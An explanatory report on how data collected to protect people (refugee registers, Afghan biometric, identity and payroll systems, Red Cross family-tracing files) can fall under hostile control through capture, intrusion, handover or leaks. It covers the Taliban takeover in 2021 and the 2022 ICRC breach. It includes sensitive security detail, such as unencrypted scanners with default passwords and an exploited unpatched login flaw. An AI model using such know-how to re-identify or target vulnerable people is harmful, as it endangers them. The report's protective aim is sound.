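# When data gathered to protect people falls under hostile control

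## What protective datasets contain and how a record identifies a person

Aid agencies, governments and armies keep records about people they mean to protect, pay or vet. These include refugee registers, judges' payrolls, the fingerprint files of workers at military bases and lists that help separated families find each other. A party that wants to harm those people and gets hold of the records can use them to track people down or recognise them. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* describes a former commander in the Afghan security forces whom the Taliban detained in November 2021, three months after they took Kabul. They took his fingerprints and scanned his irises to learn whether he had been a soldier. He said they told him that "if they could confirm it, they would kill me". The search returned no match, and they eventually let him go.

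A protective dataset is a set of records about people, gathered to protect or serve them, or to keep the people who work with them safe. The holder is the organisation that keeps the dataset and decides who may use it. Hostile control begins when a party willing to harm the people in the dataset can read or query it, even if the holder still has its own copy. The International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent points out that people who hand over their details in a crisis trust that nobody will later use those details against them.

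A dataset gathered to protect people can also serve other purposes. US forces in Afghanistan collected biometrics (measurements of the body, such as fingerprints) "from friends and foes alike", according to the National Security Archive (2021), a research institute in Washington. The system that vetted an interpreter could also help soldiers hunt a bomb-maker. For this reason, some critics reject the idea that these were good tools that fell into bad hands. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Do no harm?* argues that the harm began when American forces centralised data they knew to be dangerous. That objection is stronger against a database built largely for surveillance than against a food register, where people may go hungry if nobody records them.

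### Why the records exist

In 2025, UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, helped register 1.9 million people individually across 88 countries, down from 2.7 million in 2024, according to its *Access to territory, registration and documentation* (2026). Most of these people want to be registered. An identity document can help the holder avoid arrest and forced return to a country where they are in danger, and get access to schools, clinics and bank accounts, according to UNHCR's *Introduction to the Guidance on Registration and Identity management*.

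Other reasons relate more to the organisation's own needs. Agencies want to stop one person drawing two rations under two names, and paper cards are easy to lose or forge. In *Biometrics*, a chapter of a data protection handbook for humanitarian organisations, Marelli (2024) adds that fingerprints and irises can confirm the identity of people who have no papers. He also gives the counterargument that biometrics are not essential for handing out aid and mostly serve the agency's wish to avoid duplication and waste.

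Armies collect personal data for security. According to Brookings' *The enduring risks posed by biometric identification systems*, US forces began using biometric kits in Kosovo in 2001 so that a local worker rejected by one base could not get hired at the next. In Afghanistan, they also used handheld scanners to check whether soldiers on the Afghan payroll existed and turned up for duty. Family tracing, which the Red Cross movement calls Restoring Family Links, depends on knowing who is related to whom. A government that evacuates its former local staff needs proof that they worked for it, the names of their dependants and a way to reach them.

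### The fields that protect are the fields that expose

UNHCR's *Planning and Preparing Registration and Identity Management Systems* sets out what officials should ask at several levels of detail. Emergency registration of a family of five takes about 15 minutes and covers names, sex, dates of birth and family relationships, with an address and phone number if the family has them. Basic registration adds the parents' names, occupation, religion and ethnicity. Comprehensive registration takes about 50 minutes and adds other relatives, addresses in the home country and, for people whose refugee claim is under examination, their reasons for fleeing. Scanning the whole family's irises adds four minutes.

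Each of these fields has a protective use. The reasons for flight help decide the asylum claim, the relatives' details make reunification possible, and the address lets a caseworker find someone who needs help. An enemy who reads the same record learns why the family fears him, where they live, and which relatives he could threaten if they are not at home.

Agencies know this and disagree somewhat about what to do. IOM's *Registration* (2022), the guidance of the UN's migration agency, labels ethnicity and religion "sensitive/to be avoided in many contexts", whereas UNHCR includes both in its basic set. But IOM's minimum list contains place of origin and reason for displacement, and where villages are ethnically uniform, origin reveals ethnicity. UNHCR tells its offices to collect only what is necessary and proportionate, and in the same chapter encourages them to work towards the comprehensive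 set as their capacity grows.

As part of their vetting, recruits to the Afghan army and police named two people who would vouch for them, and the personnel system stored those people's names and addresses. This was a sensible guard against infiltrators, but it also created a list of people for the infiltrators' own side to question. The US military knew well that such fields could be used to find people, since it collected them to find insurgents. Its 2011 guide for commanders, quoted by Brookings, recommends knowing what villagers do, where they live and to whom they are related, and adds that "targeting is enhanced through the use of biometrics".

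A person's presence in a dataset can reveal a sensitive fact that no field contains. Anyone on a payroll of judges is a judge, even if the "occupation" column is empty.

### Looking up a name

The simplest way to match a record to a person is by name. The commander told Human Rights Watch that Taliban fighters at checkpoints in his area compared people's names and faces with lists of former soldiers and police. Someone who already has a name can also use the records to find that person's address and family. Names work poorly for identifying people who give a false name or carry none of their own papers. A common name matches many people, and an Afghan name may have several spellings in Latin script.

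### Searching by body

Biometric search can identify a person without being given a name. The software usually reduces each scan of a finger or eye to a biometric template, a compact numerical record, and compares templates rather than images. In verification, a woman at a food distribution point says who she is, and the software checks her new scan against the one template stored under that name. In identification, or one-to-many search, she doesn't have to say anything, because the software compares her scan with every record in the database to find out who she is.

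An agency that checks for double registration already has the second kind of system. At the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food agency, software compares each new biometric enrolment with all the existing ones and gives each pair a score. According to WFP's *Biometric Deduplication*, a score below 96 means a new person, a score above 144 means a duplicate, and a human adjudicator reviews any score in between.

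The scores are necessary because two scans of the same finger are never identical. Light, angle and dust change the result, so somebody has to choose a threshold score above which the software reports a match. A loose threshold produces false positives, matching a stranger to someone on file, while a strict one produces false negatives, failing to match a person who is on file. According to NIST, the US standards institute, adjusting the system to reduce one error increases the other.

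How often a search accuses a stranger depends on the size of the database. Daugman, in *Statistical Demands of Identification versus Verification*, gives the derivation. Let *f* be the chance that one comparison between two different people gives a false match, and let *N* be the number of records. The chance of no false match in one comparison is 1 − *f*, and the chance of none in *N* independent comparisons is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *N* times. So the chance of at least one false match in a search is

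P = 1 − (1 − *f*)^N

which is close to *N* × *f* as long as that product is small.

Suppose, for illustration, that a scanner makes one false match per million comparisons. If soldiers check a stranger against a handheld device holding 5,000 profiles, the chance of a wrong match is about one in 200. If they run the same search at the same threshold against 2.5 million records, roughly the number of people in Afghanistan whom the US military's central database covered, they will get about 2.5 wrong matches per search on average, and about 92% of searches will produce at least one.

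Even the small device is less reliable than it seems. If soldiers at a checkpoint scan 2,000 people whose records are not on it and 10 whose records are, they can expect about 10 wrong matches and at most 10 right ones, so a match has at most about an even chance of being correct.

Real systems can avoid much of this. Daugman, whose algorithms underlie many iris scanners, argues in *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches* that an iris system should tighten its threshold as the database grows. The threshold is the largest share of bits that can differ between two iris codes that count as a match. He puts the odds of a false match at one in 26 million with a threshold of 0.32, and one in 13 billion at 0.29. He calls it a mistake to multiply the often-quoted "one in a million" by the database size, because the system has already adjusted for it. NIST's *Relating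 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* applies the same formula to face recognition, but warns that a significant minority of search algorithms do not follow it. Fingerprint search has also become very accurate. According to Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale*, the company's software missed three people in 10,000 in a NIST test against 1.6 million images, with a wrong match in at most one search per 1,000. The figure of 2.5 wrong matches therefore assumes that operators use a small file's threshold on a large one, which a competent engineer would not do.

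A soldier who scans someone at a roadside decides what the match score means, though he may lack the technical skill to interpret it. A 2010 Guardian report described US soldiers near Kandahar scanning a goat herder while the device showed a rising percentage chance that he was on a watch list. The figure never reached 100%, but the soldiers took him away for interrogation anyway. WFP sends doubtful cases to an adjudicator, and the penalty for a duplicate is a deactivated registration. A party that kills people on the basis of a match has no adjudicator and may not care much about mistakes.

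A search that finds no match is just as hard to interpret. Marelli notes that manual work wears fingerprints down, and a field scanner may hold only part of the data. The Taliban scanned the commander with an American device he knew from his own service, the Handheld Interagency Identity Detection Equipment (HIIDE). According to the US Department of Defense, the HIIDE compares a person with a watch list stored on the device. It returned "no match", which wrongly suggested that he had not been a soldier. His record may have been stored elsewhere.

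One-to-many search needs a fresh sample to compare with stored records. A photograph can be enough for face recognition, and people leave fingerprints on things they touch, but an iris scan usually requires the person to be present. *Contingency Planning in the Digital Age*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), points out that the Taliban cannot scan every Afghan but could scan people at checkpoints or when they seek hospital care. People who fear being scanned may stay away from hospitals, so the database can harm them even if nobody searches it.

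### Joining lists

Records also become more dangerous when combined. For example, a food agency's list might give a man's phone number, his shelter and his children's names, but not his occupation. A leaked army payroll might list the same phone number with his rank, his unit and an address he left two years ago. Anyone with both lists could work out that he was an officer and where he lives now.

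Two lists can be joined if they share a field, such as a phone number or national identity number. A name with a date of birth also works, but with less certainty. U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, observes that identity systems become much more useful, and much easier to misuse, when they can communicate with each other. Biometrics make an unusually good shared field because people carry them everywhere. Marelli reports that most current systems are incompatible across suppliers, which makes joining biometric records somewhat harder. This incompatibility protects people less if the holder has kept the original images, because another supplier's software can produce new templates from them.

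### Why nobody can reissue an iris

A person whose address leaks can move, and a person whose name is on a list can use another. Both are difficult but work to some extent, whereas nobody can change their irises. When it announced its own biometrics policy, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) warned that retained biometric data creates "a permanently identifiable record of an individual". Biometric data collected this year will still identify the same people in 20 years, when the war that led to its collection may be over and another government may be in power.

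A website can check a password without keeping it by storing a hash, a scrambled string computed from the password. This mostly doesn't work for biometrics, because two scans of the same person always differ a little, and any change in the input produces a completely different hash. Graf Narbel and Sukaitis, technology advisers at the ICRC, describe research into biometric templates that an organisation could revoke and replace, or that would look meaningless to a thief.

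Such templates would help against somebody who steals only the file, but much less against somebody who captures the whole working system, with its scanner, software and keys. That person can scan a prisoner's eyes and have the system search for a matching record, without reconstructing anyone's iris.

### How control passes

Capture is the simplest way for a dataset to come under hostile control. The hostile party takes the building, along with the servers, the handheld devices and perhaps the staff who know the passwords. This is the typical danger in fragile settings, where the government, the front line or the data holder's access may change suddenly. The files don't have to move. For example, a ministry's payroll can stay on the same server when a hostile party takes over the ministry.

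In an intrusion, an outsider breaks into the system and reads or copies the data, and the holder may not notice for weeks. In a handover, the holder gives the records away, under an agreement or under pressure. Marelli lists national authorities and donors among those who may press agencies for their biometric data. An accidental leak may involve no adversary at first. For example, an employee attaches the wrong file to an email, and the holder can then only guess who has read it.

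A defence against one threat may be useless against another. Encryption can defeat a thief with a stolen disk, but it does nothing when the director of the organisation holding the data supplies the key. It also makes devices harder to use in the field. According to Brookings, the HIIDE was vulnerable because soldiers needed it to work offline and without fuss, so it stored many identities locally and stayed below the classification level that would have required encryption.

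Deleting records in time works against all four routes, but only for the copies that the holder can reach. Retention therefore covers how long data exists, who keeps it and in how many copies. If there are copies of a register at headquarters, with the host government and on a field laptop, a hostile party has three chances to obtain it.

AI models can also contain copies of records. A model's weights are the numbers inside it that training adjusts, and anyone who copies them has the model. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset, such as an agency's case notes or a ministry's personnel files. A fine-tuned model can store some of those records in its weights, which is called memorization, so a party that captures the model may be able to extract them without access to the register. An AI system that searches the files for a caseworker will also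 search them for whoever takes the caseworker's place.

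## The Afghan identity and payroll systems after August 2021

When the Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August 2021, they took over ministries, a supreme court and an intelligence service whose computers held the names, fingerprints and iris scans of millions of Afghans. Foreign governments had paid for most of these systems. In March 2022, Human Rights Watch published a report on six of them. Its researchers interviewed 12 Afghans who knew the systems well, six of them judges, as well as UN staff, foreign privacy and human rights researchers and two American officers. They also wrote to the US government, the European Union, the World Bank and the companies involved. One company replied but asked them not to publish its response, and the Taliban did not reply.

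Much of the evidence therefore comes from people who could no longer get into the systems to check. A later source is *DOD's Salary Payments to the Afghan Ministry of Defense* (2022), by the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), which audited American spending in the country. The table combines this report with the earlier evidence.

| System | Who paid | What it held | Where the data stood | Evidence of Taliban access |
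|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-Tazkira, the electronic national identity card | US, EU and World Bank, among others | Names back to the grandfather, place of origin, religion, ethnicity, tribal links, profession, education, biometrics | Ministry computers in Kabul and seven regions could read it | The Taliban run the ministries; no confirmed search |
| ABIS, the US military's biometric database | US Defense Department | Biometrics and personal details of suspects, detainees, job applicants and staff of US-funded projects; at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan | American servers, with extracts on handheld devices | Reported capture of some handhelds |
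| AABIS, its Afghan counterpart | US fund for the Afghan forces, with FBI support | Fingerprints, irises and photographs, including those of soldiers and police | The Interior Ministry ran it | Unknown to Human Rights Watch; Pentagon officials say the data no longer exists |
| APPS, the army and police payroll | US Defense Department | Career, address, relatives, guarantors, bank account | Interior Ministry for the police, probably the Defence Ministry for the army | Accounts conflict |
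| Payroll of the National Directorate of Security (NDS), the intelligence service | Probably the US, which funded the whole agency | Similar details of intelligence staff | NDS headquarters, Kabul | A former official said the Taliban seized equipment; unconfirmed |
| Supreme Court payroll | Possibly the EU | Judges' biometrics, addresses and families, and their cars' model, colour and number plate | Probably the court's headquarters, Kabul | Judges believe the Taliban used it; unconfirmed |

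The other main account of these databases is an investigation by Eileen Guo and Hikmat Noori, published by MIT Technology Review on 30 August 2021 and reprinted in Red Sky Alliance's *The Afghan biometric databases abandoned to the Taliban*. It reports that Afghans needed a check against AABIS to get a government job, a passport, an identity card or a driving licence, and to sit the college entrance exam. The LinkedIn profile of the system's American programme manager gave a figure of 8.1 million records, which nobody has confirmed. The army and police together had 382,000 authorised positions, so if the figure is even roughly right, most of the people in AABIS were probably neither soldiers nor police.

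The e-Tazkira system had about 6.2 million applications in process when the government fell. Staff in a regional office could look up only people from their own region, while staff in Kabul with the right permissions could look up anyone. This restriction could limit the damage if one provincial office fell, but it gave no protection once Kabul fell. A technical review that President Ashraf Ghani ordered in 2015 had already raised concerns about how the system stored and transmitted data.

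### What the handheld devices stored

ABIS stayed on American servers, so the Taliban did not capture it. Soldiers' devices uploaded scans to this central database and downloaded watchlists from it. A captured device therefore gives its new owner the last watchlist it downloaded and any stored data its last user had not deleted.

How much data a scanner held depended on the model. The two American officers told Human Rights Watch that the HIIDE, the handheld scanner the Taliban later used on the former commander, came in two generations. The first had an internal drive that stored much of what soldiers collected. The second had a better internet connection and stored less, but it still kept the profiles of people working for US projects in the area, the records most useful for reprisals. Either could hold at least several thousand profiles, each showing which American agency the person worked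 for.

The officers said that both generations were in use when Kabul fell. But the Pentagon Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Control and Accountability of DoD Biometric Data Collection Technologies* (2023) says the military took the HIIDE out of service in 2015. Old devices may have stayed with Afghan units or in storerooms, which would explain how the Taliban could use one in November 2021, but neither source confirms this.

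The inspectors also found that the Pentagon's directive on biometrics did not specify whether an encryption requirement in force since 2007 applied to biometric scanners. The requirement covered unclassified data on mobile devices, unless officials had approved the data for release. Army personnel told the inspectors that most Secure Electronic Enrollment Kit (SEEK II) scanners could encrypt their data, but that the 2015 version and the HIIDE could not. No rule required units to prove that they had wiped a device before handing it in for disposal. The inspectors reported this more than two years after the withdrawal, and officials promised a revised directive by the end of 2024.

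Alarmed by reports that the Taliban had captured biometric scanners, Matthias Marx and several colleagues from the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, bought four SEEK IIs and two HIIDEs, which are similar devices, on eBay. According to the club's own account, *CCC captures U.S. military biometrics database* (linus, 2022), none of the storage was encrypted, the only barrier was a default password printed in easily available documentation, and the researchers could export the full database of records.

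Marx paid $68 for one SEEK II, less than half the asking price. It still contained records on 2,632 people, including their names, nationalities, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans, Hill, Ismay and colleagues (2022) reported in *For sale on eBay* for the New York Times. It was last used near Kandahar in the summer of 2012. Another SEEK II, last used in Jordan in 2013, held data on American troops, probably from training, according to Gizmodo.

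*HIDE and SEEK* (kantorkel, snoopy and starbug, 2024), the researchers' slides, reports that the Kandahar device contained 24,078 fingerprints, 2,946 iris scans and 2,300 faces. The list had a field for an instruction to the soldier, from tier 1 (detain) to tier 6 (track movements). Tier 4 meant the person should not get a job or access to a base. Another field gave the reason for the scan, such as "hire screening", "detainee" or "combat encounter", but it was blank in 2,228 of the 2,632 records.

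With about 85% of the reasons for people's inclusion missing, a hostile reader would have trouble working out who had helped the Americans. Hill and colleagues found that many of the people were known terrorists or wanted by the US, while others seemed to have worked for the US government or passed through a checkpoint. A Taliban officer reading the file would find members of his own side listed. He might also mistake a farmer who was once stopped on the road for a collaborator, because nothing in the record would show otherwise.

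The club reported the problem to the Pentagon, the German army and the manufacturer. The Pentagon referred the researchers to the manufacturer, which did nothing, and the German army acknowledged receipt. Two and a half months later, the club bought another device online, and in July 2024 its members found one still for sale on eBay. The Pentagon's press secretary told the New York Times that anybody holding such a device should send it to a base in Virginia. Nobody has explained how the scanner got from Kandahar to eBay. The purchase shows that records on a lost device could stay readable for ten years, but not that the Taliban read the devices they captured.

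### What the army and police payroll recorded

Guo and Noori considered the handhelds a smaller threat than the Afghan government's own databases, above all APPS, the Afghan Personnel and Pay System. The US military commissioned it in 2016 to get rid of "ghost soldiers", invented recruits whose pay went to corrupt officials. By June 2021, the military had spent $64.8 million on it. Soldiers couldn't easily stay out, because from 2020 the US Congress allowed American salary money to go only to people enrolled in APPS.

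According to Red Sky Alliance's reprint, APPS held about half a million records with at least 40 fields each. Each record began the day a recruit enlisted and remained after he left. Staff could update records, but there was no policy for deleting them, even if the Taliban took over. One police recruitment form asked for 36 pieces of information, including the applicant's favourite fruit and vegetable. A person who had worked on the system could think of only one omission, the names of recruits' mothers, which some Afghans prefer not to share.

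The record also named the recruit's father, uncles and grandfathers, and the two tribal elders who had vouched for him. With two guarantors for each of half a million recruits, APPS could contain up to a million entries for people who had never joined the security forces, although one elder may have vouched for many recruits. A researcher quoted in the investigation compared the records to a genealogy of whole communities.

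The records were also of poor quality. SIGAR checked 175,195 of them and found 7,100 duplicate national identity numbers and 1,009 invalid ones, such as "X" or "0". Two men were listed as born in 1900, and another as joining the army in 2050. The command that ran the payroll also paid soldiers who were not in APPS, and these payments came to $32.4 million over a ten-month period from August 2018. Anyone who captured the system would therefore have found some soldiers who did not exist and missed some who did. These faults matter much less to someone looking for people to arrest than to an auditor, because the former can use the good records and ignore the rest.

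Another flaw, the lack of a working connection between AABIS and APPS, may have protected people. American and Afghan officials signed an agreement to connect the two only in February 2021, and the connection was still unfinished when the government collapsed, according to SIGAR, although Human Rights Watch wrote that the military had integrated the biometrics from AABIS into APPS early that year. Without the connection, clerks typed in a number that pointed to each soldier's biometric record. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Planning for and Implementation of the Afghan Personnel* (2019) found that APPS would accept a fake number. Someone with only APPS could look up a name, but would also need AABIS to find a prisoner's payroll record by scanning his eyes.

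### Did the Taliban get it?

A UN Development Programme employee told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban had "unfettered access to every government system" because the data belonged to the Afghan government and the Taliban were now the government. An unnamed former Afghan official told a journalist the same about APPS. In *A cautionary tale on mass data collection, from Afghanistan*, Caitlin Thompson reported for Coda Story that people with direct knowledge of the digitisation projects had confirmed that the authorities now had access to databases of personal information, which could mean any of several systems.

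On 28 March 2022, a former government adviser gave Human Rights Watch the opposite account. Technology officers at the Interior and Defence ministries and a senior employee of Netlinks, the company that built APPS, had told him that staff lost access to the system a week before Kabul fell. They believed the US had taken the servers out of the country. Four months later, SIGAR reported in a footnote to its audit that Pentagon officials said the data in both APPS and AABIS had been destroyed during the withdrawal.

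None of these accounts is conclusive. The UN employee was reasoning from who owned the data, and that reasoning holds only if the servers were still there and working. The adviser's account was second-hand. His contacts would have known that they were locked out, but they were guessing about what happened to the servers. The Pentagon officials were best placed to know, but they were explaining why they had no documents to give the auditors, and the audit lists a series of claims for which they supplied no evidence.

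The Pentagon's version is still the most plausible for APPS. That spring, the American command had said it would control the system's configuration until Afghans took full ownership, so it probably could have shut the Afghans out. The Pentagon's version is harder to believe for AABIS, because the Interior Ministry ran that database and the same officials told the auditors that the Americans had no direct access to it. The officials did not say who had destroyed the data, or how.

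Removing the APPS server would also have left copies of some of its data elsewhere. Every payday, APPS produced lists of names, units and bank account numbers, which went to the Finance Ministry and on to local Afghan banks. To clean up the data, teams had taken paper forms to army and police posts, and clerks in Kabul had typed the completed forms into an older personnel system. The UN Development Programme had also set up a police payroll in 2007 with names, ranks and bank details. These records contained much less information than APPS and did not list guarantors, but names and ranks are enough to identify police officers.

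The evacuation created new lists while the old ones were coming under Taliban control. In the two weeks between the Taliban's arrival and the last American flight, volunteers used unsecured Google forms and spreadsheets to collect the details of people trying to escape. Governments running evacuations made their own lists, and a British spreadsheet of Afghan applicants later leaked.

### Reports of the data in use

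Reports that the Taliban were using biometrics go back to 2016. That year, insurgents stopped a bus to Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, took about 200 passengers hostage and killed 12. Some of the dead were soldiers returning to base after visiting their families. Witnesses told the local police that the fighters had checked passengers with some kind of fingerprint scanner. Human Rights Watch notes that journalists reported similar checks and killings in 2017, and that every Afghan it interviewed brought up these incidents.

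Nobody has established what the scanner was or which data it searched. Afghan and American officials denied that a captured handheld device could access the wider databases. In the article Red Sky Alliance used as its source, a professor at the US Naval Postgraduate School suggested that sympathisers in Kabul had given the Taliban a copy of a military personnel database to check prints against. The scanner may also have matched nothing, and the fighters may have relied on informants or on frightened passengers giving themselves away. A former soldier who lost friends in the attack was sure that biometrics had led to their deaths, and he left both the army and the province.

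The commander's detention is the clearest evidence from after August 2021, because he saw the device and recognised it. The Taliban held him for 12 days, and on his release he discovered that he had been in a local NDS office. His account shows that they had a working scanner, intended to search for former soldiers, and considered a match reason enough to kill. It doesn't show that they had a useful database, since they found nothing on him although he had been a commander.

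The judges' accounts point more directly to particular records, though they leave more room for other explanations. One judge, known for her work against domestic violence, had already fled when Taliban members stormed her home on the night they took her city. They then went to her mother's house. She asked Human Rights Watch how they could have known the address, which she said was "only in the Supreme Court system". The timing makes it uncertain that they found it there. If she lived in Kabul, they would have had to search the court's records within hours of arriving. Almost every other city fell before Kabul did, while the government still controlled the servers. Information from a neighbour, or from a clerk with a copy of the file, would explain the visit at least as well.

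The researchers learned of another case from a Telegram group for Afghan judges. According to a post there, Taliban officials in Bamiyan arrested a judge in early December 2021 when he went to renew his passport to leave the country. Members of the group said that his fingerprints had helped to identify him. The account is third-hand, but it fits with what Guo and Noori reported about passport applications, which already required a check against AABIS. If the account is true, the Taliban could search some national biometric database three months after the withdrawal, which would be hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's statement.

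All six judges believed that the Taliban were using the payroll to look for them, and three were in hiding in Afghanistan. They had good reason to be afraid even without a database, because the Taliban had released prisoners whom some of them had sentenced and who knew their faces. One judge had heard that gunmen had killed two colleagues near their homes in Kabul, but could not confirm it. No single account can establish how much the records added to dangers like these.

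### Passwords, administrators and defectors

Several of the clearest accounts are about people rather than software. In late November 2021, a court administrator told one of the judges that the Taliban had called him in and ordered him to hand over his password for the criminal case system. That system was separate from the judges' payroll, but the same method would work on any system whose administrator was still in the city.

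A person who had helped develop one of the six systems told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban had detained two senior employees of the company that maintained it, to force the company to keep supporting it. The company refused. Human Rights Watch did not name the system, presumably to protect its source. The episode suggests that the Taliban wanted to keep at least one database running and could not do so without help. It also means that a maintenance company's staff list is itself sensitive. Some of this company's staff were still in Afghanistan.

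One of the American officers worried most that an Afghan soldier who had a HIIDE and knew how to use it might defect and go door to door with the Taliban, checking who had worked for the Americans. Foreign engineers could also help the Taliban use the technology. The National Security Archive (2021) cites a report in The Intercept in which a US Army special operations veteran said that the Taliban lacked the equipment to use the data but that Pakistan's intelligence service had such equipment.

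Six days after Kabul fell, a Taliban brigade commander, Nawazuddin Haqqani, reportedly told the news site Zenger News that his unit was already using American handheld devices to search national biometric systems, including the Interior Ministry's, for journalists and human rights activists. If true, this is the strongest available evidence that the Taliban used the systems. But Haqqani had an obvious interest in frightening journalists and activists, and Guo and Noori's experts said that the devices gave only limited access to data held elsewhere. His unit could have been searching only the lists already on the devices.

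### Registering as a farmer

Some Afghans had expected this. A former deputy commander in the armed forces gave his profession as farmer when he registered for the e-Tazkira, because he and others had known for years that the Taliban might get the records. Five of the six judges did not tell the registrars that they were judges. Aziz Rafiee, who runs the Afghan Civil Society Forum, had given his occupation as student for the older paper identity card, although he was an engineer.

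Lying about an occupation in the identity register has no immediate drawback and works against someone who has only that register, but it fails against someone who also has a payroll. The deputy commander's e-Tazkira record could describe a farmer while his APPS record gave his rank, and both would show the same name, father's name and date of birth. According to SIGAR, APPS took these details from the national identity card and also recorded the card's number. The judges could likewise keep their profession out of the identity register but not out of the Supreme Court's payroll, which also held their fingerprints and iris scans.

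A false entry can also cause trouble later, when the person applies for asylum. Human Rights Watch asked governments and the UN refugee agency to take the captured databases into account when they decide Afghan asylum claims. An officer who registered as a farmer has to persuade the people deciding his claim that he was never a farmer, even though his identity card is evidence that he was.

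## The 2022 intrusion into the Red Cross family-tracing records

In November 2021, someone broke into ICRC servers and gained access to personal data on more than 515,000 people around the world. The records belonged to Restoring Family Links, the organization's tracing service for families separated by war, disaster or migration. The Taliban had obtained Afghan records by taking over the offices that kept them, but this intrusion left the ICRC with its own copy of everything, and the ICRC took ten weeks to notice.

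### What family tracing keeps, and for how long

The ICRC runs the service with 191 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies. Their staff arrange phone calls, deliver written messages, register detainees and children who have lost their parents, and search for the missing. According to the ICRC's *Searching for the Missing, Reconnecting Families and Respecting the Dead* (2026), they received 178,329 new tracing requests in 2025 and found out what had happened to 28,693 people. At the end of the year, they were still looking for 409,855 people.

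Tracing a missing person requires the same details that a persecutor would want. A caseworker records the person's name, relatives and last known location, and colleagues may then search refugee camps, prisons, hospitals and morgues. They also need a current address or phone number for whoever made the request, so they can get in touch if they find the person. For example, when a dissident's brother opens a request from Europe, his own address is stored with the dissident's last known location and the names of relatives still at home.

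The files also cover people who never asked for help. Missing people usually can't consent to being included, and the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement's *Code of Conduct on Data Protection* (2024), which sets the rules for the tracing network, lists witnesses, neighbours and community leaders among the people whose data caseworkers may handle.

Deleting these records early would protect people from a thief, but it would also end the search for missing relatives. The ICRC still answers requests about people who went missing in the Second World War. The ICRC's *Thirty-one years apart* (2026) describes how a mother in a Ugandan refugee settlement and the son she lost in the chaos of fleeing, when he was six, found each other again after three decades. The network's code therefore gives people a right to have their data deleted from active databases, but allows the holder to keep it for long-term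 humanitarian purposes. The holder can also refuse a deletion request if it suspects that someone pressured the person into making it.

### Seventy days

Most of what outsiders know about the intrusion comes from the victim, the ICRC, which last updated its question-and-answer page on 24 June 2022 (ICRC, 2022). According to that page, the intruders got in on 9 November 2021 through a critical flaw in an authentication module, software that checks who is logging in. The ICRC had not installed the patch that would have fixed the flaw.

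Uren (2022), in *Srsly Risky Biz*, a cybersecurity newsletter, points out that the software's maker had announced the flaw on 7 September, nine weeks before the break-in. Within about ten days, code to exploit it was publicly available and the US cybersecurity agency had warned that it was being used by advanced persistent threat groups, skilled intruders who stay hidden in a network for a long time, many of them working for governments. The ICRC explained that it installs tens of thousands of patches a year and "did not apply this patch in time". In *ICRC cyber-attack*, an open letter from February 2022, its director-general, Robert Mardini, wrote that the hackers had used a vulnerability "that none of our cyber-defence systems detected", but he did not mention the patch.

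The ICRC calls the attack sophisticated because of what the intruders did once they were inside. They used hacking tools that are not publicly available, hid their programs well, and wrote code that checked for a hardware identifier so that it would run only on these servers. The anti-malware software blocked some of their files, but they had built most of them to get past it. So the intruders knew which machines they wanted and prepared for them, although anyone who had followed the security news could have got in the same way.

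In February 2021, the ICRC began a programme to improve its security, which included new software that monitors each machine for suspicious activity. Once this was running, a security company working for the ICRC noticed an anomaly, and on 18 January 2022 the ICRC confirmed that hackers had been inside its systems for 70 days. The ICRC compares this with an industry average of 212 days to discover a breach. The comparison is not very reassuring, because the date of discovery depended on when the ICRC happened to install the new software, and 70 days is ample time to copy a database.

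The ICRC announced the breach the next day. The first version of the ICRC's *Sophisticated cyber-attack targets Red Cross Red Crescent data on 500,000 people* (2022) named the target as an outside company in Switzerland that stored data for the ICRC. A footnote now corrects this, explaining that the attackers targeted the ICRC's own servers, which the company only hosted. The correction shifted responsibility to the ICRC, because the missing patch was its own. A contractor's failure would instead have raised questions about how the ICRC chose its suppliers.

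The records came from at least 60 national societies, which all stored their clients' details on the same servers, so even perfect security in a society's own offices would not have protected its records. The NonProfit Times' *Cyberattack On ICRC Compromises Data on 515,000 Clients* reports that the intruders also obtained login details for about 2,000 staff and volunteers, and that an ICRC spokesperson spoke of at least two breaches. The ICRC later gave only one date of entry, and said the attack did not spread to its other servers because the organization keeps parts of its network separate.

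### Why encryption did not help

The ICRC had encrypted the data, but the intruders could still read it. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. Caseworkers have to search tracing files by name and read them every day, so in a typical system the server has access to the key and unscrambles a record whenever an authorised user opens it. The server checks only the account, so an intruder using an authorised account can read the records too.

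The ICRC says the intruders used their tools to disguise themselves as legitimate users or administrators, which gave them access to the data despite the encryption. It has not published the technical design, so outsiders cannot say exactly where the data was decrypted. Any system that decrypts data for whoever is logged in has the same weakness. The Taliban official who ordered an Afghan court administrator to hand over his password exploited it too, without hacking tools.

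Other defences can work against an intruder who has a valid account. When the ICRC put its systems back online, it added two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. This stops an intruder who has only a stolen password, but it does much less against one who already controls the server and can wait for real users to log in or bypass the login.

In Computer Weekly's *Red Cross cyber attack the work of nation-state actors* (2022), Saryu Nayyar, the founder of the security company Gurucul, said the ICRC could have caught the false users sooner by monitoring accounts for unusual activity. That is plausible, since a caseworker might open a few dozen files in a day and has no reason to open half a million. But administrators sometimes copy a whole database, for instance to make a backup, which is one reason intruders try to get administrators' accounts.

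A stricter design would keep the keys on caseworkers' devices, so that the server never holds readable data. That would make it much harder for the server to match a mother's request in Uganda with a registration in Chad, and such matches are the purpose of a shared database. Some later ICRC designs instead keep less data, which also helps against thieves who store encrypted files in case the encryption is later broken.

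### Who took the data, and what became of it

The ICRC says it must presume that the intruders copied the data, because they had the means to do so, but they deleted nothing. As of June 2022, the ICRC knew of no publication or sale of the data, had not been in contact with the hackers and had received no ransom demand.

On the day of the announcement, a user called Sheriff claimed to have the data and offered it for sale on RaidForums, a cybercrime forum, telling Mardini to check his email and "send a figure you can pay". KrebsOnSecurity (2022), a security news site, found that Sheriff had registered with an email address that the FBI had linked to an Iranian network of fake news sites. The tip came from an anonymous person who had offered the site a donation out of ransomware money and, as the site acknowledged, had their own agenda. The information checked out, but it only connects the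 seller to Iran and doesn't show that the seller had the files.

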